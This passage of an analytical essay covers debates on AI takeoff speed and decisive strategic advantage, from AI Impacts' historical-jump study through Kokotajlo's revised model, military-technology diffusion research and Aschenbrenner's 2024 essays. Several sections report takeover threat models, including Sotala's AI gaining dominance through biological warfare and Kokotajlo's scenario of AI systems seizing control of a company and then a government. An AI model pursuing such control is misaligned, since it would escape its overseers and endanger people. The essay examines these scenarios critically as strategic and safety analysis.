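People who expected a fast takeoff often pointed to human evolution. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet humans built a civilisation and chimpanzees did not. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, so it could easily leave large improvements untouched. AI developers deliberately look for whatever makes their systems more useful, and are likely to find the easy gains early. This is a good reason to expect smooth progress where many people are working on the problem and measuring results, but a weaker one if nobody has thought to measure an important ability.

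"Slow" is a slightly misleading name for this kind of progress. The later blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the slopes of Mount Everest, which are continuous but not safe to ski down. The post describes a forecast in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

### The search for sudden jumps in history

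The dispute over continuity depends partly on how often technology jumps. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace led, looked for historical cases and paid members of the public for them. Discover magazine reported bounties of $50 to $500 when the list had only two large jumps, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* took measures such as bridge length, fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the earlier records, and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented. It classes jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and jumps of at least 100 years as large. It calls a jump robust if it departs clearly from the earlier trend, which excludes many cases where the old data were too patchy to be sure.

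Nuclear weapons show how the method works. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That is 11 more doublings, or some 5,600 years of progress at the old rate, close to the roughly 6,000 that Discover gave. Treating the old trend as a straight line instead makes the same jump equal to about three million years of progress. The measured size of a jump therefore depends heavily on the curve chosen, though this jump is enormous on either curve.

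The finished study had 21 case studies covering 38 trends. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years, from 63 separate events. Only ten events produced large jumps that the researchers considered robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of them.

| Event | What was measured | The jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 metres to 62.5 |
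| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message across the Atlantic | More than a week to a few hours |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | Another large jump, after the first cable had failed |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Height reached by a man-made object | About 1 mile to 25 |
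| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | About four times that of the fastest liners |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Far beyond the earlier trend |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 2 times TNT to 4,500 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of about 14 hours |
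| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | About 30 degrees above absolute zero to over 90 |

The telegraph jumps were among the biggest. *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress* puts them at 2,085 and 1,335 years of earlier progress.

Grace counted at least one large, robust jump in 32 per cent of the trends, and such jumps made up about 14 per cent of all the progress measured. The average trend had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a jump in any year. But the researchers had picked trends in which they suspected jumps, so the true rate across all technology should be lower. The two trends related to AI had no substantial jumps. Chess programs improved so steadily that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, a neural network that advanced image recognition, was only a few years ahead of its trend.

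Some of the jumps were predictable. Aircraft speeds were rising faster than ship speeds, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until aircraft could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Once they could, years of improvement in their speed showed up in the record all at once. AI might have similar thresholds if a system that can do nearly all of a job is worth much less than one that can do all of it.

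The list gives less support to the idea that a technical jump brings military dominance. The Paris Gun shelled Paris from 75 miles away, but it carried only a small payload and was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. Nuclear weapons and long-range missiles changed the military balance far more than the other eight, and in both cases the rival superpower caught up within about four years. Bostrom's dates put the United States first with intercontinental missiles, although the Soviet Union made the first successful test in 1957. His dates seem to mark when each side had missiles ready to use.

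Nuclear weapons also jumped in energy density, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in how much destruction a dollar could buy. A critic in the discussion *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that anyone can make the bomb look continuous by choosing such a measure. To the critic, the important fact was that physics allows an explosive about a million times more energy-dense than chemical ones. Both measures are useful, because energy density shows what the technology could eventually do and cost helps explain why the United States still had so few bombs in 1948.

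Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany faster growth. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She described this as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a sign of faster progress to come, and rivals would have less time to catch up than the first advance alone suggested.

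### Arguments for AI risk without a sudden jump

Bostrom had worried about a decisive advantage mainly because the AI itself might hold it. Between 2018 and 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the classic arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky in talks and interviews. He thought the arguments depended on one system leaping from modest to overwhelming abilities while the rest of the world stayed much the same. If progress is gradual, weaker systems will misbehave first, in ways people can notice and try to correct, and the most capable system will face many others not far behind it.

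Garfinkel also doubted that AI helping with AI research must produce an explosion. Research consists of many different tasks, and machines are likely to take them over one by one, so their contribution may grow smoothly. He concluded that the classic arguments were too abstract to support much confidence and that people had accepted them with surprisingly little detailed criticism, though he didn't conclude that AI was safe.

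Tom Sittler had described a related change in the arguments for worrying about AI in a 2019 essay. The early case depended on a sudden jump that gave one system a decisive advantage. By 2019 many people who still considered AI extremely important no longer expected such a jump. They worried instead about systems slowly escaping human control, governments or criminals misusing AI, and wars that AI might provoke. Sittler pointed out that few people had defended these newer arguments in as much detail as Bostrom had defended his.

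These criticisms weaken the claim that a single program is likely to gain a decisive advantage. They apply less to a large state that leads in a fast but continuous race. A government doesn't need a sudden jump if it can build its advantage over several years and its rivals can't keep pace.

### Sotala on gaining an advantage in one field

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff*, Kaj Sotala (2016) had already argued that a sudden takeoff would be sufficient for an AI to gain a decisive advantage, but isn't necessary. The AI would only need some offensive ability good enough to beat the defences against it. He suggested that people had assumed a sudden takeoff because an AI that is far better at everything obviously has such an ability, so nobody has to specify which one.

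Sotala's example was an AI that is much better at biological warfare than humanity is at defending against it, and moderately good at logistics and production. If attack is easier than defence in some field, a fairly small edge there might be enough. He quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers usually benefit from new technology first because they are more nimble and it is easier to destroy than to protect. Schneier also thinks society mostly wins anyway, because attackers have not been able to do enough damage.

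Sotala added that how much power an attacker needs depends on what it wants to survive the attack. An AI that depends on human power stations would lose its electricity if it destroyed the people who run them. One that cares about living people needs subtler methods than one that does not. This makes his example a poor guide to states. A government that released a plague would endanger its own population, and most governments would want to trade with the defeated country or govern it. Dominating the world is therefore much harder for a state than gaining the ability to wreck it.

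Grace's reading group had discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a real case of a small force with better weapons. One reader argued that the victories were no fluke, because a few hundred men had beaten millions twice. Others replied that the Spaniards benefited from disease and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo joined the discussion years later and argued that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. The conquests are decent evidence that a modest lead can be enough to defeat a divided enemy, but weaker evidence that it can be enough against a united one.

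### Kokotajlo's thirty years

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo, who also worked on the AI Impacts search, made the most detailed argument that gradual progress could lead to a decisive advantage. He accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would at some point be able to take over the world if it chose to.

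He began by rating countries' military strength with chess's Elo system, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the world of 1910. More generally, he thought that at several points in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. A single ironclad steamship might have beaten a fleet of the previous generation, and modern pilots could shoot down aircraft 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition.

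If a 30-year lead was enough then, and future progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. This agrees with the earlier formula for the capability gap, 2^(L/D), because the gap stays the same if the lead and the doubling time both shrink tenfold.

Readers disputed the historical premise. One argued that if the Germany of 1939 were moved to 1910, its army would soon stop functioning, because Germany depended on imported fuel and raw materials, lacked the reserves for so large a conquest, and could not have got enough good fuel and steel from the factories of 1910. Kokotajlo first answered that Germany would overrun western Europe before its economy collapsed, or else retool within a year or two. After hearing more about German supplies, he accepted that the reader might be right. The objection applies Hanson's argument about trade to armies, since an advanced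 army also depends on the economy around it for supplies.

The same reader brought up Afghanistan, where the American forces that invaded in 2001 faced an enemy whose serious weapons mostly dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989. The overall gap was therefore perhaps close to 30 years, yet the invasion still ended in political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but wasn't sure what it implied for AI. Another reader doubted that better warship designs had given anyone a lasting lead, because every country with the shipyards switched to each new type once it appeared and the race began again.

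### How a project might build up such a lead

Kokotajlo also had to explain how one project could get years ahead when the rest of the world does far more research. In his model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Every project can use all the published discoveries and its own secrets. Suppose public research produces 1,000 ideas a year, the leading project keeps 10 a year secret, and its nearest rival keeps 9. The leader always has access to the most ideas, although the rest of the world discovers about a hundred times as many as it does. Its advantage over the rival grows by one idea every year.

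The model holds only if the leader keeps its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little while research sped up 10 to 100 times, because people would still work in ordinary companies and governments. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thought a whole economy was much leakier than one AI project. He also thought the leader could do without customers for about five years, since DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, was then losing about a billion dollars a year and had never made a profit.

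He imagined the leading companies becoming secretive early in the takeoff, with one of them a year ahead. Leaks and sales might cut that lead to six months. He wrote that six months would then equal 15 to 150 years of progress in the Industrial Revolution, but his own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. His threshold was 30 years, so a six-month lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

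Christiano objected in the comments that a project that sells nothing has less money for computers and falls behind projects that sell their work. Another reader pointed out that in an economy growing that fast, at least a tenth of world output might go into AI, and even Google could hardly keep up without earning money from its work. But the same reader noted that a company can sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the whole growing economy and spend the money on a secret project.

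That exchange narrowed the disagreement. Christiano said it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead and easily win a war, and that doing so would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted only that a company or small group could do it.

### The mistake he found in his own argument

Kokotajlo had planned to improve the post within two weeks. He later wrote that he never did, because he realised while writing his replies that the argument contained a big mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo (2021) recommended leaving the post out of a collection of the best posts of 2019. He thought none of the commenters had noticed the mistake.

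He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In his model the leader's advantage in hoarded ideas grows, and he had assumed that its advantage in time would last too. But when everyone makes discoveries ten times faster, a rival needs only a tenth of the time to find the same number of missing ideas. In the numerical example above, the leader is three ideas ahead after three years, but its rival is then gaining about 1,000 ideas a year, so the lead is worth roughly one day.

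The table follows a project that starts three years ahead and keeps the same number of extra ideas while the world speeds up.

| Pace of progress | Lead needed for a decisive advantage | What the three-year lead has become |
|---|---|---|
| As in the Industrial Revolution | 30 years | 3 years |
| 10 times faster | 3 years | 3.6 months |
| 100 times faster | 3.6 months | 11 days |

The leader falls short by a factor of ten in every row. Kokotajlo's original argument in effect compared the three years needed after the acceleration with the three years the leader had before it.

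The result changes if the leader makes its own progress. Kokotajlo compared two projects that hoard everything to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's ideas come from public research, that research acts like a wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration, and the lead in time shrinks. By this analogy, a three-year lead would eventually fall to about 3.6 months or less. The argument therefore depends on how much of its progress a leading group can make by itself, which Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about in 2008.

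One reader wondered whether the power to take over the world might depend on the number of extra ideas, regardless of how long a lead they give. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that his model was rough. A few secret ideas could matter disproportionately if one of them makes a new weapon possible. Otherwise, a fixed number of secret ideas is worth less as the public stock of ideas grows.

Kokotajlo kept two of his premises, that faster progress shortens the lead a conqueror needs and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common. But he told a reader that his corrected argument pointed to "something close to the opposite conclusion", because leads shrink automatically when many groups share in the progress. He still thought one company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several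 years, though he gave no calculation for this. He also thought his critics had been picturing the wrong kind of conflict, in which a company fights the American government. He imagined the company taking control of the government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, probably after its own AI systems had taken control of the company.

Kokotajlo remained puzzled that his model made takeovers look so hard when history seemed full of them. He thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely with AI than in the past, partly because spies might not speed up as much as researchers. That assumes the leader can keep its secrets. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said security experts at major AI companies had told him that the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated the companies.

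## Research on how fast rivals copy military technology, 2010 to 2024

Kokotajlo's model depended on how quickly a leader's secrets reach its rivals, and he could only guess at that. Political scientists have studied how quickly states copy real weapons, and for a long time most of them assumed that copying was fairly easy. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz expected the major powers' weapons to become much alike, because states compete and imitate each other. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron had argued that latecomers even have an advantage, since they can avoid the pioneer's mistakes and spend what they save on improvements.

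Some successful weapons are easy to copy and soon reach every state that wants them, but others stay with one or two countries for decades.

### Money and reorganisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz proposes adoption-capacity theory, which holds that how fast rivals copy a military innovation depends on its *financial intensity* and the *organisational capital* needed to adopt it. Financial intensity depends mainly on what each unit costs and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Organisational capital is a military's capacity to change how it recruits, trains and fights.

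A cheap innovation that fits easily into existing forces should spread fast and give its inventor little advantage. An expensive one that fits just as easily should favour states that are already rich. New organisations should adopt a cheap but disruptive innovation sooner than old ones. An innovation that is both expensive and disruptive should spread slowest and give its first users the longest advantage.

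Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to reorganise. Britain completed the first one with a full-length flight deck in 1918, so the basic design was never much of a secret. But a navy that wants to fight with carriers has to train aircrews and deck crews, build escorts, and promote aviators over officers who made their careers on battleships. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, carriers spread further after the Second World War than the ability to use them as a fleet. Most countries relied on the United States for protection, or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers instead of building their own. The Soviet Union had the money and good naval experts, but it never built a carrier comparable to the American ones. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of the book in an Emirati military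 magazine, attributes this partly to the organisation that a dominant navy needs.

Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require much less reorganisation, and even a crude bomb is enormously powerful. They therefore widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. As more scientists learned how to build them, the cost fell and poorer states could acquire them. A state can also pay for a bomb programme gradually, whereas a partly built carrier fleet is of little use.

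Suicide bombing costs almost nothing. Hezbollah used it in Lebanon in the early 1980s, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka adopted it in 1987, and Hamas followed in 1993. Yet the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never did, though both had explosives and experience. Horowitz argues that old, successful groups were too resistant to change to adopt it. Critics writing for H-Diplo | ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, objected that he measured a group's flexibility by its age when size would be a better measure. Other scholars think that supporters of the IRA and ETA would not have tolerated suicide attacks.

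That dispute exposes a weakness in the theory. A weapon's cost is easy to calculate, but it is hard to tell in advance which militaries are flexible enough to use it. If an analyst judges flexibility by which militaries eventually adopted the innovation, the theory can explain any outcome.

### Why stolen plans may not be enough

Horowitz thought that copying the hardware itself was not especially difficult. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (International Security, 2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that this is no longer true because military technology has become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 ran on 5.6 million.

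The difficulty comes from fitting the parts together. A machine with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs of parts that might interfere with each other, while one with 300,000 parts has about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

A copier therefore needs what the Gillis call *absorptive capacity*, meaning laboratories, precise machine tools, test ranges and a workforce that has built similar things before. In the early twentieth century, a country could borrow much of this from civilian industry. Rolls-Royce, a car maker, delivered reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them. But modern weapons need skills that few civilian companies have. For example, three loose screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the skin can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

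The Soviet Union ran into this problem with submarine propellers. An American spy ring told it how the US Navy made quiet ones, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Gillis end their account there, but in the 1980s the Soviet Union bought suitable machines from the Japanese company Toshiba, in breach of Western export rules. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines.

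Much of the knowledge is also *tacit*, meaning people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. In the 1990s and 2000s, the United States tried to reproduce a material it had made for its nuclear warheads in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and almost all the experts had left, so the effort took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed. Klaus Fuchs was able to give Moscow a very detailed account of the implosion bomb, but a defector from the F-35 program could explain only a small part of the aircraft, because more than 6,000 engineers have worked on it.

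### Dreadnoughts and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two rising powers that tried to match the best weapon of their day.

HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906 with a main battery of only big guns and with steam turbines instead of piston engines. It made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of serious experience building warships. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran its naval programme, had discouraged research on turbines because he feared that more expensive ships would lose him support in parliament. German yards kept designing old-fashioned ships until late 1905, although they had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903.

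Germany still caught up within a few years. Its first comparable battleship, Nassau, entered service in October 1909, and by 1910–11 German companies were making modern turbines without foreign help. Six inches of Krupp armour was about as strong as eight inches of British armour. According to the Gillis' figures, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

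China had far more help in copying the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117, an earlier American stealth aircraft, after it came down in Serbia in 1999. Western aerospace companies had set up joint ventures in China. China also spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015.

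| | Germany and the dreadnought | China and the stealth fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's weapon enters service | December 1906 | 2005 |
| Rival's first answer enters service | October 1909 | Late 2016 or 2017 |
| Lag to a first answer | Just under 3 years | 11 to 12 years |
| Lag to similar performance, in the Gillis' judgement | 3 to 5 years | Not yet similar in 2018 |

In 2018 China's J-20 fighter was still easier to detect from the sides and rear than the F-22. Its engines could not keep it above the speed of sound without afterburners, which burn a great deal of fuel. An engine meant for it had exploded in a ground test in 2015. Copying had not saved much money either. The Gillis put a J-20 at $100 million to $120 million and an F-22 at $143 million, and they call this a saving of 14 to 20 per cent. Those prices give a saving of 16 to 30 per cent, which is still modest for a plane with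 weaker engines.

The two cases differ in more than complexity. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), by the political scientist Robert Farley, points out that Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technology, and that Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun ship first but built theirs more slowly. He suggests precision-guided weapons as a closer modern parallel, and China has mastered those better than stealth. Germany also started much closer to the leader than China did, with Krupp's steel and a first-class chemical industry. China's aircraft factories had been building Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. A follower that starts further behind would probably take longer to catch up, even if the technology were no harder to copy.

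Japan is a better comparison because we can look at the same country in two periods. In 1905 its navy mostly sailed British-built ships, and by the 1920s its dockyards could build warships as good as anyone's. In the 1980s and 1990s, when Japan was rich and led the world in much of electronics, it developed the F-2 fighter from the American F-16 with American help. The F-2 cost at least twice as much as the F-16 and was no better. Japan's history suggests that complexity slows imitation, but it doesn't show how much of China's twelve years was due to complexity.

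### China's air force in 2025 and 2026

Farley also said that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. The Gillis responded in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), which still called the United States unrivalled in stealth.

*The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* (RUSI, a British defence institute, January 2026) says that China had about 50 relatively immature J-20 fighters in 2020 and was building around 20 a year. By late 2025 it had some 300 in service and was reportedly building about 120 a year of an upgraded version that RUSI calls technologically mature. In *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (2026), Thomas Newdick reports a specialist's estimate that the factory had delivered about 500 by mid-2026. The United States stopped building F-22s in 2011 and has 185, of which 143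 are assigned to combat units. At the reported rate, China builds more J-20s in two years than the United States has F-22s.

That comparison somewhat overstates China's position, because the United States and its allies also fly more than a thousand F-35s. The figures are also estimates, which Western analysts piece together from serial numbers, satellite pictures and public reports.

The J-20's engine remains a weak point. China has replaced the plane's Russian engines with its own WS-10 series, but the more powerful WS-15, intended to let the plane cruise faster than sound, has been slow to arrive. *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth fighters* (Li, 2026) quotes a Chinese commentator who says that the domestic engines already allow supersonic cruise. Yet the upgraded J-20As that appeared at the Zhuhai air show in December 2026 still had WS-10 engines.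 *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) says that the WS-15 might still be having problems, or that China might have judged the latest WS-10 good enough. In engines, China still had not clearly matched a plane that the United States put into service 21 years earlier.

The Gillis were right that stolen blueprints would not let China skip the hard engineering, and they said explicitly that China might eventually succeed. But they gave little warning of how fast the balance could shift once China could build an adequate stealth fighter. Annual output of the fighter rose about sixfold in five years while one major component was still second-best.

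China has also found ways to acquire tacit knowledge. RUSI reports that experienced former Western aircrew have trained Chinese pilots, and that Chinese exercises have become much more complex and realistic since 2020. Hiring such people gives China skills it could not get by stealing files. It also gives less reason to expect China to repeat Iraq's mistakes of 1991. Biddle's simulations had shown that the coalition's advantage depended heavily on those mistakes.

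China has also gone beyond copying. RUSI considers its progress in air-to-air and surface-to-air missiles perhaps its most striking. A state that can shoot down stealth fighters, or the tanker aircraft that refuel them, has less need for comparable fighters of its own.

### Ding on spreading a technology at home

Matching a leader's best product may be the wrong goal altogether. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that technological revolutions change the balance of power mainly through economic growth, and that the growth goes to the state which spreads the new technology most widely at home. (He uses "diffusion" for this spread through a country's own industries, whereas elsewhere here the word means the spread of a technology to rivals.)

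Ding's theory is about *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity and the computer. They keep improving, nearly every industry can use them, and their full benefits come only after people have developed complementary inventions, which takes a long time. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and about half only around 1920. Owners had to redesign their factories before they gained much from electricity.

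According to a better-known theory, states rise by dominating new industries and collecting the early profits. Ding tests it against his own in three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the better research laboratories and led the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the most productive economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through many American industries. By the late 1980s, Japanese companies sold about half the world's semiconductors, but American businesses used computers more widely, and Japan never overtook the United States. In each period, Ding says, the winner's success depended more on training many ordinary engineers and linking them to companies than on brilliant inventors.

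Three cases can't rule out other explanations. Japan's financial crash and ageing population surely contributed to its slowdown in the 1990s, and the United States had a continent's worth of resources and customers a century earlier. Ding's theory explains who grows richer over several decades, but if a lead could bring military victory within a year, that slower contest might never take place.

### What the theories imply for AI

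AI fits none of these theories well, because a model is expensive to develop but anyone who has the finished file can copy it for almost nothing.

| Theory | Prediction for a technology that is costly to develop but cheap to copy | Feature of AI that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption capacity (Horowitz) | It reaches many states quickly, and the advantage goes to those that reorganise around it | Companies develop it for civilian markets |
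| Complexity (Gilli and Gilli) | Rivals may get the program, but still need years to build it into weapons or to develop its successor | Autonomous weapons combine intricate software and hardware, and engineers learn by trial and error |
| Diffusion at home (Ding) | Being first matters little, and the advantage goes over decades to the state whose industries use it most | Almost every industry can use it, after adapting how it works |

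In a 2018 article, Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon. He expected it to spread quickly and first movers to gain little, as long as companies led its development and military uses stayed close to civilian ones. He thought a lead could last longer if the most useful systems were purely military or needed very expensive computing.

*U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Is Still Possible* (2021), a Council on Foreign Relations blog post, argues that the United States can still lead in AI. It responds to a former Air Force software chief who had resigned saying that the country had no chance against China in fifteen to twenty years. The post argues that no first mover in AI could keep its advantage, because researchers publish nearly everything, so the winner will be whoever organises its data and fits AI into its forces. It cites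 an estimate that up to 80 per cent of the time spent creating an algorithm goes into preparing data.

Part of that argument is now dated. In 2023 OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, and other leading developers have become more secretive too. Rivals can still gain from open-weight models, distillation and theft. The point about organisation is less dated, since an army can have an excellent model and not know what to do with it.

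Gilli and Gilli expected military AI to make imitation harder still, because autonomy makes already complex machines more complex. Their argument is persuasive for an autonomous fighter, which still needs an engine and years of flight tests, but less so for a program that plans cyberattacks or analyses intelligence. A thief can run a stolen model without knowing how it was trained, whereas the stolen blueprints of a jet engine would not give him the skill to build one. Each running copy of the model still needs chips and electricity, so it costs more than copying the file. To build the next model, the thief would also need staff and experience that he did not steal.

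Ding expects AI to follow the same pattern as electricity. He thinks China's reputation in AI rests too much on its inventions, and that the United States is better placed to spread the technology because far more of its universities employ active AI researchers. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the same reasoning to armed forces. They expect AI to change militaries gradually and in many areas at once, and to favour those that can draw on a broad base of civilian skills.

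All this evidence comes from periods when people had to learn each new technology and reorganise around it at human speed. Gilli and Gilli, judging the AI of 2018, doubted that machines would change that. They wrote that AI could complement engineers' creativity and intuition but not replace them. If AI systems can do much of the trial and error, they could shorten the years that China spent on its fighter, but they could also speed up work on the leader's next aircraft. Whether the lag shrank would depend on who had the better systems and how much of the work still required physical tests.

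## The argument that a lead of months could be decisive, 2024 to 2026

Gilli and Gilli assumed that people would keep doing most of the trial and error behind new weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed the opposite in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, and then most other research, and he concluded that whoever had such systems first would dominate everyone else militarily. He thought a lead of one to three years, or perhaps even "mere months", could be enough.

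### From automated research to a disarming strike

Aschenbrenner argued that once AI can do the job of an AI researcher, an AI company can run millions of copies day and night. He thought they might make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Within months, AI would then go from roughly human level to *superintelligence*, far beyond any person. The leader would have the equivalent of billions of brilliant scientists and engineers.

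A government could put them to work on weapons. Aschenbrenner imagined the military progress of the twentieth century, from horses and trenches to stealth aircraft, happening in less than ten years. Meanwhile, robot factories would multiply and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

Aschenbrenner expected the resulting military advantage to defeat even nuclear deterrents. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Mouse-sized drones could slip across borders and sabotage warheads, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Gubrud made much the same list in 1997, but attributed the capabilities to molecular assemblers rather than AI.

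Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the value of such a lead. He estimated that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology, and gave the death toll as 292 for the coalition and 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. (His casualty figures differ somewhat from Biddle's and Conetta's, but the imbalance is similar.) If AI compresses a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead over Iraq. Kokotajlo had made a similar calculation in 2019.

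The same calculation doesn't show that a lead of months would be decisive, because military technology would have to advance 80 to 120 times faster than normal for three months to equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner reached his shorter figure by suggesting that the first superintelligences might be decisive by themselves, before anyone had deployed them widely, because they could shut down a rival's forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with small swarms of drones, or design new biological weapons. This argument depends on a few specific weapons working the first time, and he gave no estimate of how long they would take to build and test.

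The Gulf War comparison also leaves out the time needed to build weapons and train crews, which the coalition had done beforehand. A country with a lead of months in AI research would have new designs but few weapons built from them. In Aschenbrenner's argument, robot factories would close that gap, but he suggested economic growth of only tens of per cent a year. If one country's economy grows at 30 per cent a year and its rival's at 3 per cent, the ratio between them rises by 26 per cent a year and takes about ten years to rise tenfold.

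### Why he wanted two years

Aschenbrenner thought the United States could lose its lead. He expected China to build power stations faster and to steal what it lacked. He rejected the objection that thieves would lack tacit knowledge, arguing that Chinese engineers could already run large training projects and that someone could explain the key algorithms to them in a one-hour call. He thought anyone who stole a finished AI model that could do AI research could start their own intelligence explosion without that explanation.

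He also wanted a long lead for safety. He thought that with a lead of only two months the United States would rush ahead without checking whether it could control its own systems, whereas with two years it could stop for six months at a critical point and still be ahead. Once it was clear that the United States had won, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules against the spread of dangerous technology. He doubted that an earlier treaty would hold, because a country that cheated could win everything in a few months.

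Similar reasoning soon appeared in policy. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, defended limits on chip exports to China. He argued in part that AI can help build better AI, so a temporary lead might become a lasting one.

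### When a fixed lead gives a growing advantage

Under the earlier formula for the capability gap, a fixed lead gives a fixed advantage. If capability doubles every four months, a leader that stays three months ahead will always have AI about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's.

Aschenbrenner's argument needs growth that speeds up as AI improves. In the simplest case, an AI that is twice as capable also improves at twice the percentage rate. Capability then follows

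C(t) = k/(T − t)

where k is a constant and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. A rival on the same path, L behind, stands at k/(T − t + L). The leader's advantage is therefore

(T − t + L)/(T − t)

| Time left before T | Time for capability to double | Advantage from a 3-month lead | Advantage from a 1-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| 3 months | 6 weeks | 2 | 1.3 |
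| 1 month | 2 weeks | 4 | 2 |
| 0.05 years (18 days) | 9 days | 6 | 2.7 |

As in Bostrom's example, the advantage grows although the lead stays the same.

Growth must slow before T, because no real quantity becomes infinite. Suppose it stops completely when the leader is 18 days from T, with AI 20 times as capable as it was a year before T. The rival reaches the same level three months later, and the advantage disappears. The leader's AI is more than twice as capable as its rival's for a little under five months, and more than four times as capable for about seven weeks. In this model, a short lead gives a temporary advantage, which is decisive only if the leader can turn it into usable force before the rival catches up.

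### Leaks, chips and experiments

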